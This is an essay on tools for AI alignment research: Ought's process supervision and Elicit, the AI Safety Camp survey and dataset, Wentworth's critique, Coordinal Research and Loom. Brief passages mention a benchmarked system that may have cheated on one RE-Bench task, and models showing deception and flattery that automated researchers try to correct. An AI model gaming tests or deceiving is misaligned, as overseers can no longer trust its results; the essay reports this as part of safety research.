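The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the system works well enough or time and money run out. The fourth step is hard when a system queries a model hundreds of times per answer, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a free program that records every step the system takes. It shows these steps as a tree that the developer can expand and as a table for comparing many steps of the same kind. Selecting a step displays the exact text that went into and came out of the model.

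The team tried the method on three problems: identifying placebos in medical trials, tracing what happened to the participants in those trials, and answering questions about papers on natural language processing. They started from Elicit's existing way of answering questions about papers, in which a small model called monoT5 picked the most relevant paragraph and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, answered from that paragraph alone. All scores below come from test cases the team set aside during development.

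| Task | Test cases | Elicit's existing method | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants adhered to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

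In the placebo task, the existing method misclassified 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. In every case, monoT5 had missed the clearest paragraph about the placebo. The new version queried the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. It also used a second method, which listed the groups in the trial, looked for one that resembled a placebo group, and checked whether participants could tell which group they were in.

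The ICE traces showed that the second route contributed almost nothing. Whenever the model found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell the placebo from the treatment, so it returned "unclear". It did this even for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin whose placebo came in an identical bottle with an identical label. A person reading the trace can spot this mistake in seconds, but the score of 98% does not show it. This is good evidence for Ought's belief that visible steps help people find faults.

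It is weaker evidence that the task needed a language model, because a simple program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly. But that program could describe only 10% of the placebos.

For adherence, the existing method made 64 mistakes, and 51 of them were wrong answers that the paper did not mention adherence. All 51 happened because monoT5 had chosen the wrong paragraph. When the team supplied the right paragraphs by hand, the same answering step scored 77%, so the search caused most of the mistakes.

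The team's best fix for the search was to score each paragraph by how likely the answering model was to respond with "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ that the model gives to the *t* pieces of this sentence, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*). A low score suggests that the paragraph contains the answer. The new version selected every paragraph with a low enough score, instead of just one, and found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%.

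That raised the adherence score from 53% to 61%. The team gained the rest by showing the model example answers written by experts. Without them, the model might report that two groups of patients had "good compliance" with a food supplement and leave out how much they consumed. The final version made 40 mistakes instead of 64 and no longer invented anything, but in 12 cases, up from 6, it reported adherence information that wasn't in the paper.

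The team designed this method for medical trials. They then replaced the examples with ones from language processing and applied the method to 100 questions from QASPER, a public set of questions about papers in that field. It improved the score even more there, which suggests that the method is not specific to medicine.

These results support Ought's way of working more than its larger theory. Some of the tests were small. The rise from 25% to 65% was an increase from 5 correct descriptions out of 20 to 13. For adherence and QASPER, the best version kept the old one's two stages, finding paragraphs and then writing an answer. The team improved each stage but did not break the question into smaller ones. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods helped mostly by getting the model to use long texts better. Text-davinci-002 could handle only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of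 words) at once, fewer than many papers contain.

The paper states a more important limit, which is that the supervisor was always the developer and had the correct answer. Two contractors had each written an answer, and an Ought employee had turned these into a final one, often with substantial changes. The developers therefore used known outcomes to choose their fixes, even though they understood each fix. Ought had proposed process supervision for work without known answers, and this experiment can't show whether people would find the faulty step in such work.

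Reppert and colleagues expected AI to eventually take over the loop, including diagnosis and repairs. They thought process supervision was ahead at the time only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. Without much better tools, they wrote, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

### From a non-profit to a company

Elicit grew quickly, at first by word of mouth, from about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 to about 10,000 that August. In Ought's February 2022 survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit disappeared, slightly above the 40% that technology companies aim for. In April 2023, a librarian's review titled *Elicit* (Kung, 2023) still described Elicit as a free tool from a non-profit lab.

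In September 2023 Elicit became an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It announced $9 million in funding and more than 200,000 monthly users. Ought sold the new company the intellectual property behind the product, and most of Ought's staff moved there.

Ought's board, made up of Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell. According to Ought, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. They took advice from non-profit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. The board thought the best way to pursue Ought's mission was for Elicit to become a company, which could raise money and grow. It also considered the sale financially sensible for Ought, which received a stake in Elicit. The board described the shared mission as making sure that progress in machine learning helps people reach good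 answers to hard questions. It did not mention process supervision in its statement.

Ought itself became nearly inactive. Its board expected this to last for the next few years, and said that Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought had argued for supervising steps, but it no longer had a research programme of its own, and Elicit had to earn money from customers who wanted good literature reviews.

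In the Latent Space interview, which took place after the split, the hosts said Elicit had reached $1 million in revenue within four months. It had 12 staff and charged by credits, so people paid more for more thorough work. The founders thought the mission and the business were aligned, since a research tool that didn't help people find the truth would not sell. When Elicit later raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, it reported more than 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand from academic research into decision-making in general.

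By October 2026 the company said on its website that over 5 million researchers trusted Elicit. This is probably the number of people who have ever signed up, so it can't be compared with the monthly figures.

### How accurate Elicit is

In 2025 Elicit had a free version and two paid ones, Plus and Pro, and only Pro had a dedicated mode for systematic reviews. In mid-2026 the company replaced separate limits for each feature with a monthly allowance. Elicit now searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and the company markets it to governments and makers of drugs and medical devices as well as universities.

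Independent researchers have found that Elicit's searches miss many relevant studies. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, took four published reviews and tried to find the same studies with Elicit Pro in February and March 2025. On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. For a review of the harms of vaping, it found 16 of 58. But across the four reviews, it found 11 studies that the original teams had missed.

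On average, 41.8% of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. This comparison favours Elicit, because its papers had already been through automatic screening, while people had yet to screen the papers from the original searches. The comparison of missed studies favours the original searches, since the list of relevant studies came mostly from them.

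Elicit's visible steps helped Lau and Golder find errors in how it screened papers, but not in how it chose which papers to screen. Elicit first chose the 500 papers it rated most relevant, then screened them against a list of criteria and displayed the results in a table with a column for each criterion. The table showed that Elicit had rejected one eligible study for scoring 4.8 when the score had to be above 4.8, and had accepted nine studies from before 2015 despite an explicit rule against them. But most of the losses happened when Elicit chose the 500 papers. Of the 91 relevant studies it left out, 76 were in the Semantic Scholar database that it searched. Lau and Golder could identify the missing studies only because they already had the finished reviews, which someone starting a new review would not have.

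The company's own tests are more favourable. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, used a standard set of biomedical questions and found 60.3% of the relevant papers among Elicit's first 50 results, compared with 40.3% for the best of four web search services. Elicit's first 50 results still left out about 40% of the relevant papers, which is too many for a systematic review.

Elicit is more reliable at extracting information from papers that a user supplies. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared its output with human summaries of 20 trials, on seven items for each. Half of Elicit's entries gave the same information as the human ones or more, and only 4.3% differed from or contradicted them. But the other 45.7% left out something important, and for the effects of the treatment, which readers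 usually care about most, this was true of 19 of the 20 trials.

That test took place in 2024, and a later one found few errors. A 2026 review, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, used Elicit to produce first drafts of its data in September and October 2025. People disagreed with about 0.9% of the entries, although these affected 3 of the 15 studies. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of such tools, concludes that people should still verify what Elicit extracts, and notes that repeating a search has sometimes produced different results.

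### Whether Elicit still supervises the process

Elicit's founders said after the split that they still worked out which steps an expert takes and got models to do each one reliably. They did this for safety, and also so that developers could find out which step failed when an answer was wrong. If a single model does everything and a new version gets worse, the developers can do little about it.

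But better models had already let Elicit shift from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation, as its founders described it. The 2022 version had to choose a paragraph before it could answer, so users knew where the answer came from. Once models could read a whole paper, Elicit could get the answer first and then look for passages that supported it. It also used a second model to estimate how confident the first one should be, and marked doubtful answers so users would check those first.

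This is a weaker form of supervision than the one Ought proposed. A supporting passage can show that an answer is right, but not that the model reached it by reading that passage. The founders recognised this problem. One could test for it by deleting the passage and seeing whether the answer changes, but doing this for every answer would be expensive.

Elicit also now uses large general models instead of the small, single-purpose components that Ought had in mind. According to the review of low-carbohydrate diets, in late 2025 it relied mostly on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, and users could not choose which one it used. Those companies trained the models partly on people's ratings of finished answers. Elicit can check what the models produce at each step, but it cannot control how they learned to produce it.

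In August 2026 the company launched the Elicit Research Agent, which gathers evidence from many sources and produces reports, figures and calculations. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (2026) describes how a user can ask it to look for new evidence on a cancer therapy every Monday, update a summary and report what has changed. The agent decides what matters, and the person reviews the result. In the Latent Space interview, the founders had predicted that people would choose each step at first, that models would learn to predict those choices, and that eventually there would be no reason to wait for the person.

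Elicit retains part of the original idea. In *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) argue that much of a researcher's expertise lies in the process they follow, such as which sources they check and what evidence they put first. They present a feature for saving such a process so that colleagues can reuse it. Elicit also links each claim to sentences in its sources. Users can therefore still check much of the work, but Elicit no longer resembles the system Ought proposed. The independent studies above tested earlier versions, so they don't show how well people catch the agent's mistakes.

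### How much alignment research Elicit served

Elicit was never mainly a tool for alignment researchers. In April 2022 Ought knew that at least 8% of its users, about 120 people, were affiliated with the rationality or effective altruism communities. Much of the alignment field came from those communities, but many of these users probably worked on other things. Even if all the roughly 400 people then working on AI safety had used Elicit, they would have made up only 0.2% of its users in September 2023.

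Elicit also didn't suit most of the work alignment researchers did. It searched academic papers and did best with questions about measured effects, while much alignment research was conceptual and appeared in blog posts and online discussions. Ought planned to add other sources and other kinds of questions, such as the best arguments for and against a claim, but most Elicit users came from fields like biomedicine. The clearest early use related to AI was in policy, where researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, cited Elicit in three publications.

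Ought had expected to help alignment mainly by demonstrating a safer method of building AI. Elicit showed that people would use and pay for a product made of separate steps, but not that such a product could stay competitive without large models that other companies had trained on outcomes.

Elicit was also available to people who make AI more powerful. In August 2022 someone asked Ought whether a system for high-quality reasoning could be used just as well to plan military robots. Ought replied that every tool has some unintended uses, but that Elicit would help most with the tasks it was made for, and that the lab could monitor and restrict its use if necessary. A year later Elicit said that researchers at OpenAI used it, and listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an investor.

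## The "accelerating alignment" projects and their survey of researchers

Unlike Ought, the AI Safety Camp team wanted to make tools only for alignment researchers. Its members included Jacques Thibodeau, Logan Smith and Jan Kirchner. When they announced the project in March 2022, they compared its motivation to Elicit's, but they planned to keep the human more closely involved in each task.

Their first ideas were fairly modest. One was a language model that would summarize existing research or expand a rough outline into a draft for the Alignment Forum, the website where much of the field publishes. Another was a brainstorming tool that would suggest counterexamples, counterarguments and new directions. The team was optimistic partly because its members had enjoyed writing and brainstorming with language models.

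### Getting ready for a stronger model

The team was preparing for a future model that it called GPT-(N−1), presumably the last generation before one powerful enough to be dangerous. It wanted to have interfaces, prepared text and a group of engineers ready when that model came out, so that researchers could immediately get high-quality alignment work from it. Ideally, people would use the tools mostly for alignment during the first six months after release. The team built early versions for GPT-3 to find out what was useful while the stakes were still low.

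The team used "accelerating alignment" to cover both helping human researchers and having AI generate alignment research, so this plan did not commit them to keeping humans at the centre. Nearly all the tools it described in 2022 were meant to help human researchers.

The six-month head start would disappear if capabilities researchers could use the same tools, which the team thought quite likely if it published them with flashy demonstrations. It therefore said it would not release any dual-use tool and kept most of the project private. The main exception was a collection of alignment texts, which anyone could download.

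### What 22 researchers wanted

To find out what to build, the team put a survey online with its announcement and interviewed a few researchers. The survey received 22 responses, and the team published the results later that year.

Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but the balance depended on the kind of research. Conceptual researchers mostly read papers and forum posts, wrote notes, summarised research and looked for connections between ideas. Programmers spent by far the most time writing and fixing code. One estimated that this took up 70–75% of their time on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

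Some respondents spent little of their time on the work they considered most valuable. One spent half their time programming experiments and only 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the highest impact. Another spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas with others and found it their most valuable activity, but knew too few people to do more of it. When the team asked where insights came from, the most common answer was talking to other people.

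The bottlenecks that respondents named fell into a few groups:

- **Reading:** There were too many papers and posts, the relevant ones were hard to find, and understanding them took a long time.
- **Writing:** Drafting and editing were slow, and it was hard to explain ideas accessibly.
- **Ideas:** People struggled to formulate problems, choose a direction and think of concrete experiments. One had the opposite trouble and had produced far too many ideas to organise. Some of that person's notes were on paper for security, so they could not even search them.
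- **Code and mathematics:** Turning an idea into a working experiment took a long time, and so did finding a suitable mathematical model for an intuition.
- **Other people:** Respondents lacked feedback and collaborators, and often did not know who was working on what. One said their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good enough to share.

The team then listed some possible tools and asked respondents to assume that these would work. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from AI versions of their favourite alignment researchers that could give feedback on their drafts. Respondents also wanted summaries. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments, and people would vote on which ones to move to the real forum.

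Some respondents questioned whether faster writing would help at all. One worried that easier writing would produce more half-formed thoughts and make good material harder to find. Another expected readers to overlook good ideas from newcomers because there would be so much more to read. A third wanted the outline-expanding tool to test whether arguments were sound, and feared it would instead fill the gaps with whatever sounded most convincing.

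Another commenter thought that tools for understanding large bodies of scientific literature would not speed up alignment very much and might speed up neutral or harmful research. This criticism applied to Elicit as much as to the team's own plans. The commenter thought alignment might depend more on understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people who knew what they were doing. In the interviews, people asked for more practical things, such as a tool that cited papers for its claims, pointed out what was new in a paper compared with others they had read, or turned a recorded conversation into a blog post.

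These results are a weak basis for choosing a product. If there were about 300 technical researchers in 2022, the team heard from around 7% of them, all of whom had seen a post about AI tools and cared enough to answer. About half of the respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum, and Thibodeau wished more academics were involved. Respondents assumed the tools would work, so their answers show what they needed but not whether GPT-3 could provide it. One respondent doubted that AI would be capable enough for the most valuable tools before it was too late. The team also used GPT-3 to pick out the key points of the written answers, which could have introduced mistakes.

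The team saw a further problem with asking researchers about their habits, because those habits are probably far from ideal. A tool that speeds up someone's current routine may be less useful than one that changes it. The team therefore expected to learn more from prototypes that people could try.

### The dataset

The team needed alignment texts for its tools to search, summarise and learn from. A commenter on the announcement asked how well a model fine-tuned on the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, could summarise new posts. The commenter had not tried this because they guessed the model would do poorly even on blog posts. The team replied that it was already collecting texts and working towards fine-tuning models on them.

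By June 2022, the collection held about 89 million tokens, or 54 million words. It included 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, 1,326 blog posts, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 23 books. The team copied posts from websites and converted e-books and PDF files to plain text. It ran recordings through speech recognition and paid contractors to correct the results. For the papers, it started from a 2020 bibliography and added later work by hand. It also collected general AI papers, quantum physics papers and more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the field, to compare with the alignment texts.

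This collection contained three forum posts for every alignment paper, which suggests how much Elicit's search of academic papers left out.

Kirchner and colleagues, who included Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds of the AI safety company Conjecture, also used the collection to map the field. By their count, the number of articles published each year on the Alignment Forum and arXiv grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Most researchers had published fewer than five articles, while six had published more than 60.

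The team sorted the articles by subject using SPECTER, a model that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Articles on similar subjects get similar lists. A second program reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map, and k-means, a standard method, divided the articles into five groups of nearby points. The team looked at who published most in each group before naming it.

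| Group | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Clarifying basic concepts and finding formal definitions for them |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people prefer and keeping AI systems from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
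| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions |

Work on foundations was the oldest and largest group. It appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of it. Stuart Armstrong alone had 154 of the 988 articles. The team concluded that this research was poorly connected to more applied work. The map doesn't establish that these groups are the field's natural divisions, because the number of groups was partly the team's choice and articles with similar wording don't necessarily use similar methods.

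The number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to fall sharply after 2019. The team suspected that it had missed recent papers, so it trained a classifier to find them. The classifier learned to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cited. Given one random paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team ran it on arXiv's whole AI section and added 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. With these included, publications on arXiv grew as quickly as those on the forum.

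Kirchner and colleagues described the classifier's performance as good. It reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, but alignment research is much easier to separate from physics than from closely related AI research. The classifier added more than six times as many papers as the team had gathered by hand, and some of them were probably ordinary AI research. It was more useful as a first filter for someone looking for new papers than as a way to measure the field.

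The team also built prototypes for exploring the map, summarising long articles, and searching and comparing articles.

In 2022 a commenter on McKenzie's overview of automating alignment research argued that the collection of alignment texts was far too small to train a model to do original work. By the commenter's figures, Minerva, Google's model for solving mathematical problems, had learned from about 5 billion tokens of people solving similar or harder problems clearly and correctly, while the alignment collection contained only about 100 million tokens. Very little of that text consisted of clear and correct solutions, and alignment researchers could not easily write more of them because they had not solved the problems yet.

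The commenter thought that either researchers could settle for writing and coding assistants trained on general text, or someone could make AI vastly better at getting useful ideas from little data. The second worried the commenter because it would be a major advance in capabilities. The objection does not apply to the search and summary tools, which need only existing texts.

### Wentworth's objection to the tool-builders

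In March 2023 John Wentworth, who had already doubted that models could help with the hard parts of alignment, criticised the people who wanted to build tools for alignment researchers. He thought other cognitive tools like Google search, which was weak but plainly useful, could give alignment research a reasonably large boost. But most of the people he heard from had almost no experience with the hard problems, and he suspected that many had turned to tool-building to avoid working on them.

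He compared them to the founders of a start-up that makes products for biologists. He guessed that if none of the founders has done much laboratory research, their chance of building something very useful falls by about a factor of ten if they study their users carefully, and by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if they don't. The AI Safety Camp team had surveyed and interviewed its users, so at worst the factor of ten would apply.

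Wentworth expected inexperienced builders to automate the wrong step. He went through four kinds of tool, starting with the one whose builders understood the work least:

1. **A program that uses a language model to produce random ideas.** Wentworth thought random ideas were the last thing the field was short of.
2. **A better environment for writing code.** He would try it, but an experiment took him hours or days to code and weeks or months to choose.
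3. **A theorem prover.** Most of his work consisted of finding the right mathematical definition or measure for a vague idea. A prover could tell him that a definition would not let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was.
4. **A model fine-tuned to suggest definitions.** This is aimed at the right step, but he imagined looking at the training examples and finding them completely ad hoc, because the person who collected them did not know what a robust definition looks like.

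As an illustration of the second example, a tool that makes coding instant would shorten a project by about 7% if someone takes six weeks to choose an experiment and three days to code it. The fourth example shows why he thought user studies were not enough. An experienced researcher may recognise a good definition without being able to explain what makes it good, so a builder can't learn this by asking.

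The survey supports part of this argument. Respondents said they found it hard to generate ideas, but they mostly struggled to formulate problems and choose directions, and a supply of random ideas would not help much with that. The programmers, however, spent more time on coding than on anything else. A coding tool would have helped them much more than it helped Wentworth, whose research was mostly conceptual.

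In another comment on McKenzie's overview, written in 2022, Wentworth had explained what it means to understand a step before automating it. Someone who wanted to automate feeling how hot things are might build a machine that touches an object and describes the heat in words. A thermometer is far more useful, because its inventors noticed that a single number predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. Most of the value came from discovering that pattern, and the automation was the easy part. He advised people who wanted to automate explaining research to study explanations that had helped many readers, work out why they had helped, and write a few themselves before thinking about machine learning.

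He gave similar advice in 2023, saying that tool-builders should work on alignment directly until they had made some progress, and only then consider building tools. They could also find an experienced co-founder, though he counted at most a few dozen people who had worked on the central problems for more than a couple of years. He thought an occasional adviser would not be enough.

Another option was to study how science works in fields where researchers have not yet agreed on the basic concepts, and to build tools for all such fields. Wentworth thought this was about as hard as learning to train large numbers of researchers as good as the Nobel Prize winners of the early twentieth century. He thought one group, Conjecture, was taking this route fairly competently but underestimating the difficulty.

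He also described what he would build, but warned that his guesses were probably wrong in many ways. In about two years of training researchers, he noticed that many of their key skills consist of mentally tracking something. A good mathematician pictures an example while following a proof, and a good writer keeps in mind what the reader is thinking at each point. Other people can't see this happening, but experts can often explain it when asked what they are tracking.

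Wentworth wanted tools that would put this information on a screen. A tool might keep a concrete example next to a proof and update it at every line. This would free the researcher's memory and make their thinking easier to share. He recommended building a prototype for one person or a handful of people, focusing on making them much more productive, and correcting the design quickly. Even then, he did not expect more than a five- to tenfold gain, because most of the important thinking would still pass through the human.

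### Replies to Wentworth

Several people defended the random ideas. One argued that people tend to keep thinking in the direction they started in, and that a language model can make suggestions random enough to change that direction but relevant enough to be useful. A colleague could do the same, but a model is always available and takes up nobody else's time. The same commenter, who had not tried this, warned that a researcher who took the suggestions too seriously might start preferring ideas that sound right to ideas that work.

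Another commenter answered that if a solution requires getting *n* yes-or-no choices right, there are 2^*n* possible combinations. With 100 choices that is about 10^30, so random guessing would never find the right one. The first commenter replied that the random ideas were not supposed to solve the problem, since the human would still choose the direction and do the work.

A third commenter thought that a field without agreed foundations might need stranger ideas more than deeper work on existing ones. Wentworth replied that understanding the problem's known constraints mattered more than having a new approach, because nearly all randomly generated ideas would violate those constraints. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the claim that Wentworth was basically wrong. Wentworth accepted the commenter's point that GPT did not even produce new bad ideas.

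One commenter challenged the factor of ten, guessing that inexperience makes success 30–80% less likely, not 90%. The commenter argued that the products that had sped up research most, such as spreadsheets, Google Scholar and coding assistants, were general-purpose, and that their makers could not have been experts in every field that used them. The commenter called this evidence meagre and knew of no single product that had tripled anyone's research output. They suggested that people test a tool by asking whether they would get more done in three hours with it or nine hours without it.

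If the general-purpose products are typical, they weaken Wentworth's case for expertise, but they also weaken the case for building special tools for alignment researchers, since the most useful tools might come from companies that have never thought about alignment.

Commenters agreed more about tools for finding existing mathematics. One noted that the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason under deep uncertainty, had worked out a good deal of mathematics from scratch before learning that some of it already existed. A tool that pointed them to the right area of mathematics could have saved them the effort. Someone with a good understanding of mathematics, not necessarily an alignment researcher, would need to choose examples for the tool. Another commenter thought tools for abstract work like this were less likely to help capabilities research.

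Thibodeau mostly agreed with Wentworth. He had already taken six months off from building tools to do alignment research at MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, but did not think that had been long enough. He planned to alternate between doing research and building tools for whatever slowed him down, using what he learned from each to improve the other. That way, the tools would have at least one user, himself. After a while he would check whether they were making a large difference and, if not, consider returning to research full-time.

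He also wanted to imagine how someone might eventually solve alignment, then work backwards to the tools they would have needed. He was aiming for at least a tenfold speed-up, which was the top of Wentworth's range, or for tools that led to specific breakthroughs. He admitted that he did not know when to give up if the approach was not working.

In a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Paul Christiano had given another reason to combine the two kinds of work. He wrote that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant part of why he was optimistic. But if alignment research is the most important task to automate, doing a lot of it by hand may be one of the best ways to prepare, because it produces the understanding and the examples that automation needs. Doing research by hand also answers the objection about Minerva, though slowly, since a few hundred people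 can't write billions of tokens of good research.

### What became of the projects

The team released the dataset, the code for collecting it, the paper and the survey results. Only the dataset has known users outside the team, all of them reported by Jacques Thibodeau himself. He said that someone on OpenAI's alignment team used it and that, as far as he knew, people at Anthropic used it to evaluate models. He also said it became the source of texts for Stampy.ai, a website that answers questions about AI safety. There is no public account of what OpenAI or Anthropic learned from the dataset.

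Even less is known about the tools. Anyone could use Elicit, so independent researchers could measure how many studies it missed. Nobody outside the team could test the private prototypes this way, and the team published no figures on how many people used them or how much time they saved. Other researchers and funders therefore had little reason to believe that the tools worked, though the lack of evidence does not show that they failed.

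Thibodeau continued to work in private. In June 2024 he announced in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes*, his series of short posts, that he was focusing more on an "Alignment Research Assistant" and looking for people to help. He planned for several language models to manage different parts of the research process, and he hoped to make alignment researchers 10 to 100 times more productive. On another occasion he was unsure whether to tell a leading AI company exactly what he was building, because he could not be certain that it would speed up only alignment. He considered using the tool to make progress on alignment before sharing the details.

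In early 2025 he and Ronak Mehta, a machine learning engineer who had also been through MATS, founded Coordinal Research. Their funding appeal described two products. Seed was a workflow that helped a researcher refine an idea, connect it to open questions and turn it into a detailed plan with some initial code. The other was an automated system that took a research plan, read the background literature, wrote and ran the code, and reported the results. The appeal put the system's cost at roughly $100 for a project of reasonable size. Coordinal intended to give only vetted alignment researchers access to the system and to publish only its output.

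The project had moved a long way from summaries and brainstorming, and its second product was meant to do much of the research itself. Coordinal argued that someone had to start early because companies were already using such systems for capabilities research and safety researchers would take time to adopt them.

Coordinal raised $10,000 in donations and then $125,000 from investors, and became a for-profit company. It ran workshops for MATS on using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but Mehta thought these were mostly unsuccessful. Mehta and Thibodeau parted amicably in October 2025. Mehta carried on, for a time with another partner, and in early 2026 tested the automated system on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR. Over a month, he spent about $30,000 and raised the system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale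 where 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. On six of the seven tasks, the model reliably achieved its results without cheating.

That was a good technical result, but these tasks measure general AI engineering skill, which is at least as useful for capabilities research. It also didn't show that alignment researchers would benefit. When Mehta showed the application to a friend in February 2026, the friend could not work out how to use it. In April a funder turned down his request for $1 million, saying he had too little research experience. Mehta stopped work on Coordinal and left the company dormant.

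Mehta explained that he had built the system for himself and shown it to almost nobody, because he rarely thought it was ready. Wentworth had recommended building for one person, but also getting constant feedback from that person. Design choices that made sense to Mehta confused his friend. Mehta also said he had tried to be founder, researcher and infrastructure engineer at once, while spending much of his time raising money.

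His broader explanation was that the large AI companies build most tools of this kind anyway, and faster than a small group can. Claude Code made one of his early systems obsolete, and later versions included features much like those of other tools he had written. This undermines the AI Safety Camp team's original plan for a six-month head start. The team had wanted to have its own tools ready when a strong model arrived, but by 2025 the companies that made the models were also selling tools for using them, to both capabilities and alignment researchers. Others could also invent similar methods even if the team kept its own private.

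In a later note, Thibodeau listed technologies that his start-up could speed up to protect people from a superintelligent AI. They included hardware that screens orders for synthetic DNA, sensors that detect new pathogens, and physical switches that shut down data centres.

Kirchner moved towards full automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The AI researchers could tell whether an idea had worked because public benchmarks already measured each failure. Conceptual research has no such benchmarks, and in 2022 one of the survey's respondents said their biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea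 was any good.

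## Loom, an interface for steering a language model by choosing among its outputs

In Loom, a language model writes several continuations of a text, the user picks one, and the model continues from there. Loom is more general than the AI Safety Camp team's tools, each of which was designed for a particular task, such as summarising an article or expanding an outline. A researcher who goes by janus built Loom for GPT-3 and later described using it in an appendix to *Cyborgism*.

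### Why one prompt has many continuations

Because a base model picks each token at random, running it twice on the same prompt usually gives two different texts. Suppose a story breaks off after "She opened the letter and", and the model gives "read" a probability of 30% and "smiled" 10%. One run might pick "read" and another "smiled", and a page later the two stories may share only their opening.

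Keeping all the continuations and continuing each one several times produces a tree. With five continuations at every branch point, it has 25 branches after two rounds and 3,125 after five. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) calls this tree a multiverse and gives two reasons its branches differ. The same situation can develop in different ways, and the text can leave open what the situation is. If a story has not established whether a mentor is good or evil, the mentor will be loyal in some branches and a traitor in others. Reading the branches can alert a writer to an ambiguity they had missed, which might also help someone drafting an argument.

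Some points in a text are better for branching than others. In the middle of a set phrase, a model may give one token a probability above 99%, and forcing it to pick another produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell therefore describe a method that tries different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token at 99% produces one branch, while tokens at 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% produce four.

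### How Loom works

Going by the features listed in socketteer's *loom*, the program's published code and instructions, a session runs roughly like this:

1. The user writes an opening, which becomes the root of a tree.
2. Loom asks the model for a chosen number of continuations and adds each one to the tree as a "child" of the opening.
3. The user reads them and moves to the one they want to keep. The others stay in the tree.
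4. The user generates again from there, and the model continues the text of that branch.
5. If the branch turns out badly, the user goes back to an earlier point with the arrow keys and picks another continuation or generates new ones.
6. The user can edit the text anywhere and save the new version beside the old one. They can also split a passage to branch from the middle of it, or replace a single token with another that the model might have picked.

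One view displays the current branch as continuous text, and another displays the whole tree as a diagram. Bookmarks, chapters and search help the user find things in large trees. The largest tree janus made has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300.

*Cyborgism* gives two reasons for working this way. The user can abandon a branch as soon as the model makes a mistake or strays from the topic. Users also develop a sense of how the model behaves, because they see a sample of its possible outputs instead of just one.

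Reynolds and McDonell tested an early interface of this kind with five users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with GPT-3. Three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But a poor design could easily overwhelm users with text or damage their feeling that the work was their own. When the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. Reynolds and McDonell responded by developing easier ways to edit and rearrange text and to take notes. A test with five fiction writers isn't enough to tell whether the method suits research, but researchers would probably have these problems too.

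### From AI Dungeon to Loom

In the summer of 2020, janus began spending hours a day on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3. janus let the model write mostly without interruption, often about historical figures, instead of playing the game. The stories soon drifted into surrealism or psychological horror. janus retried, shortened or edited any continuation that spoiled what was good in them.

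The first continuation was usually far worse than the best the model could produce, so janus retried often, waiting 15 seconds each time. Often several continuations seemed worth pursuing, but the game could not store branches. At first janus kept them in linked Google documents, then in a diagram program. The interface janus wanted would generate many continuations at once, save them all in a tree and let the user edit the whole text.

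janus first built a web app that controlled many AI Dungeon games in parallel and displayed up to a dozen continuations together. The writing improved so much that janus almost believed AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, though it had not. In one of these stories, a character found the operating manual for an imaginary "Loom of Time". janus built the real Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

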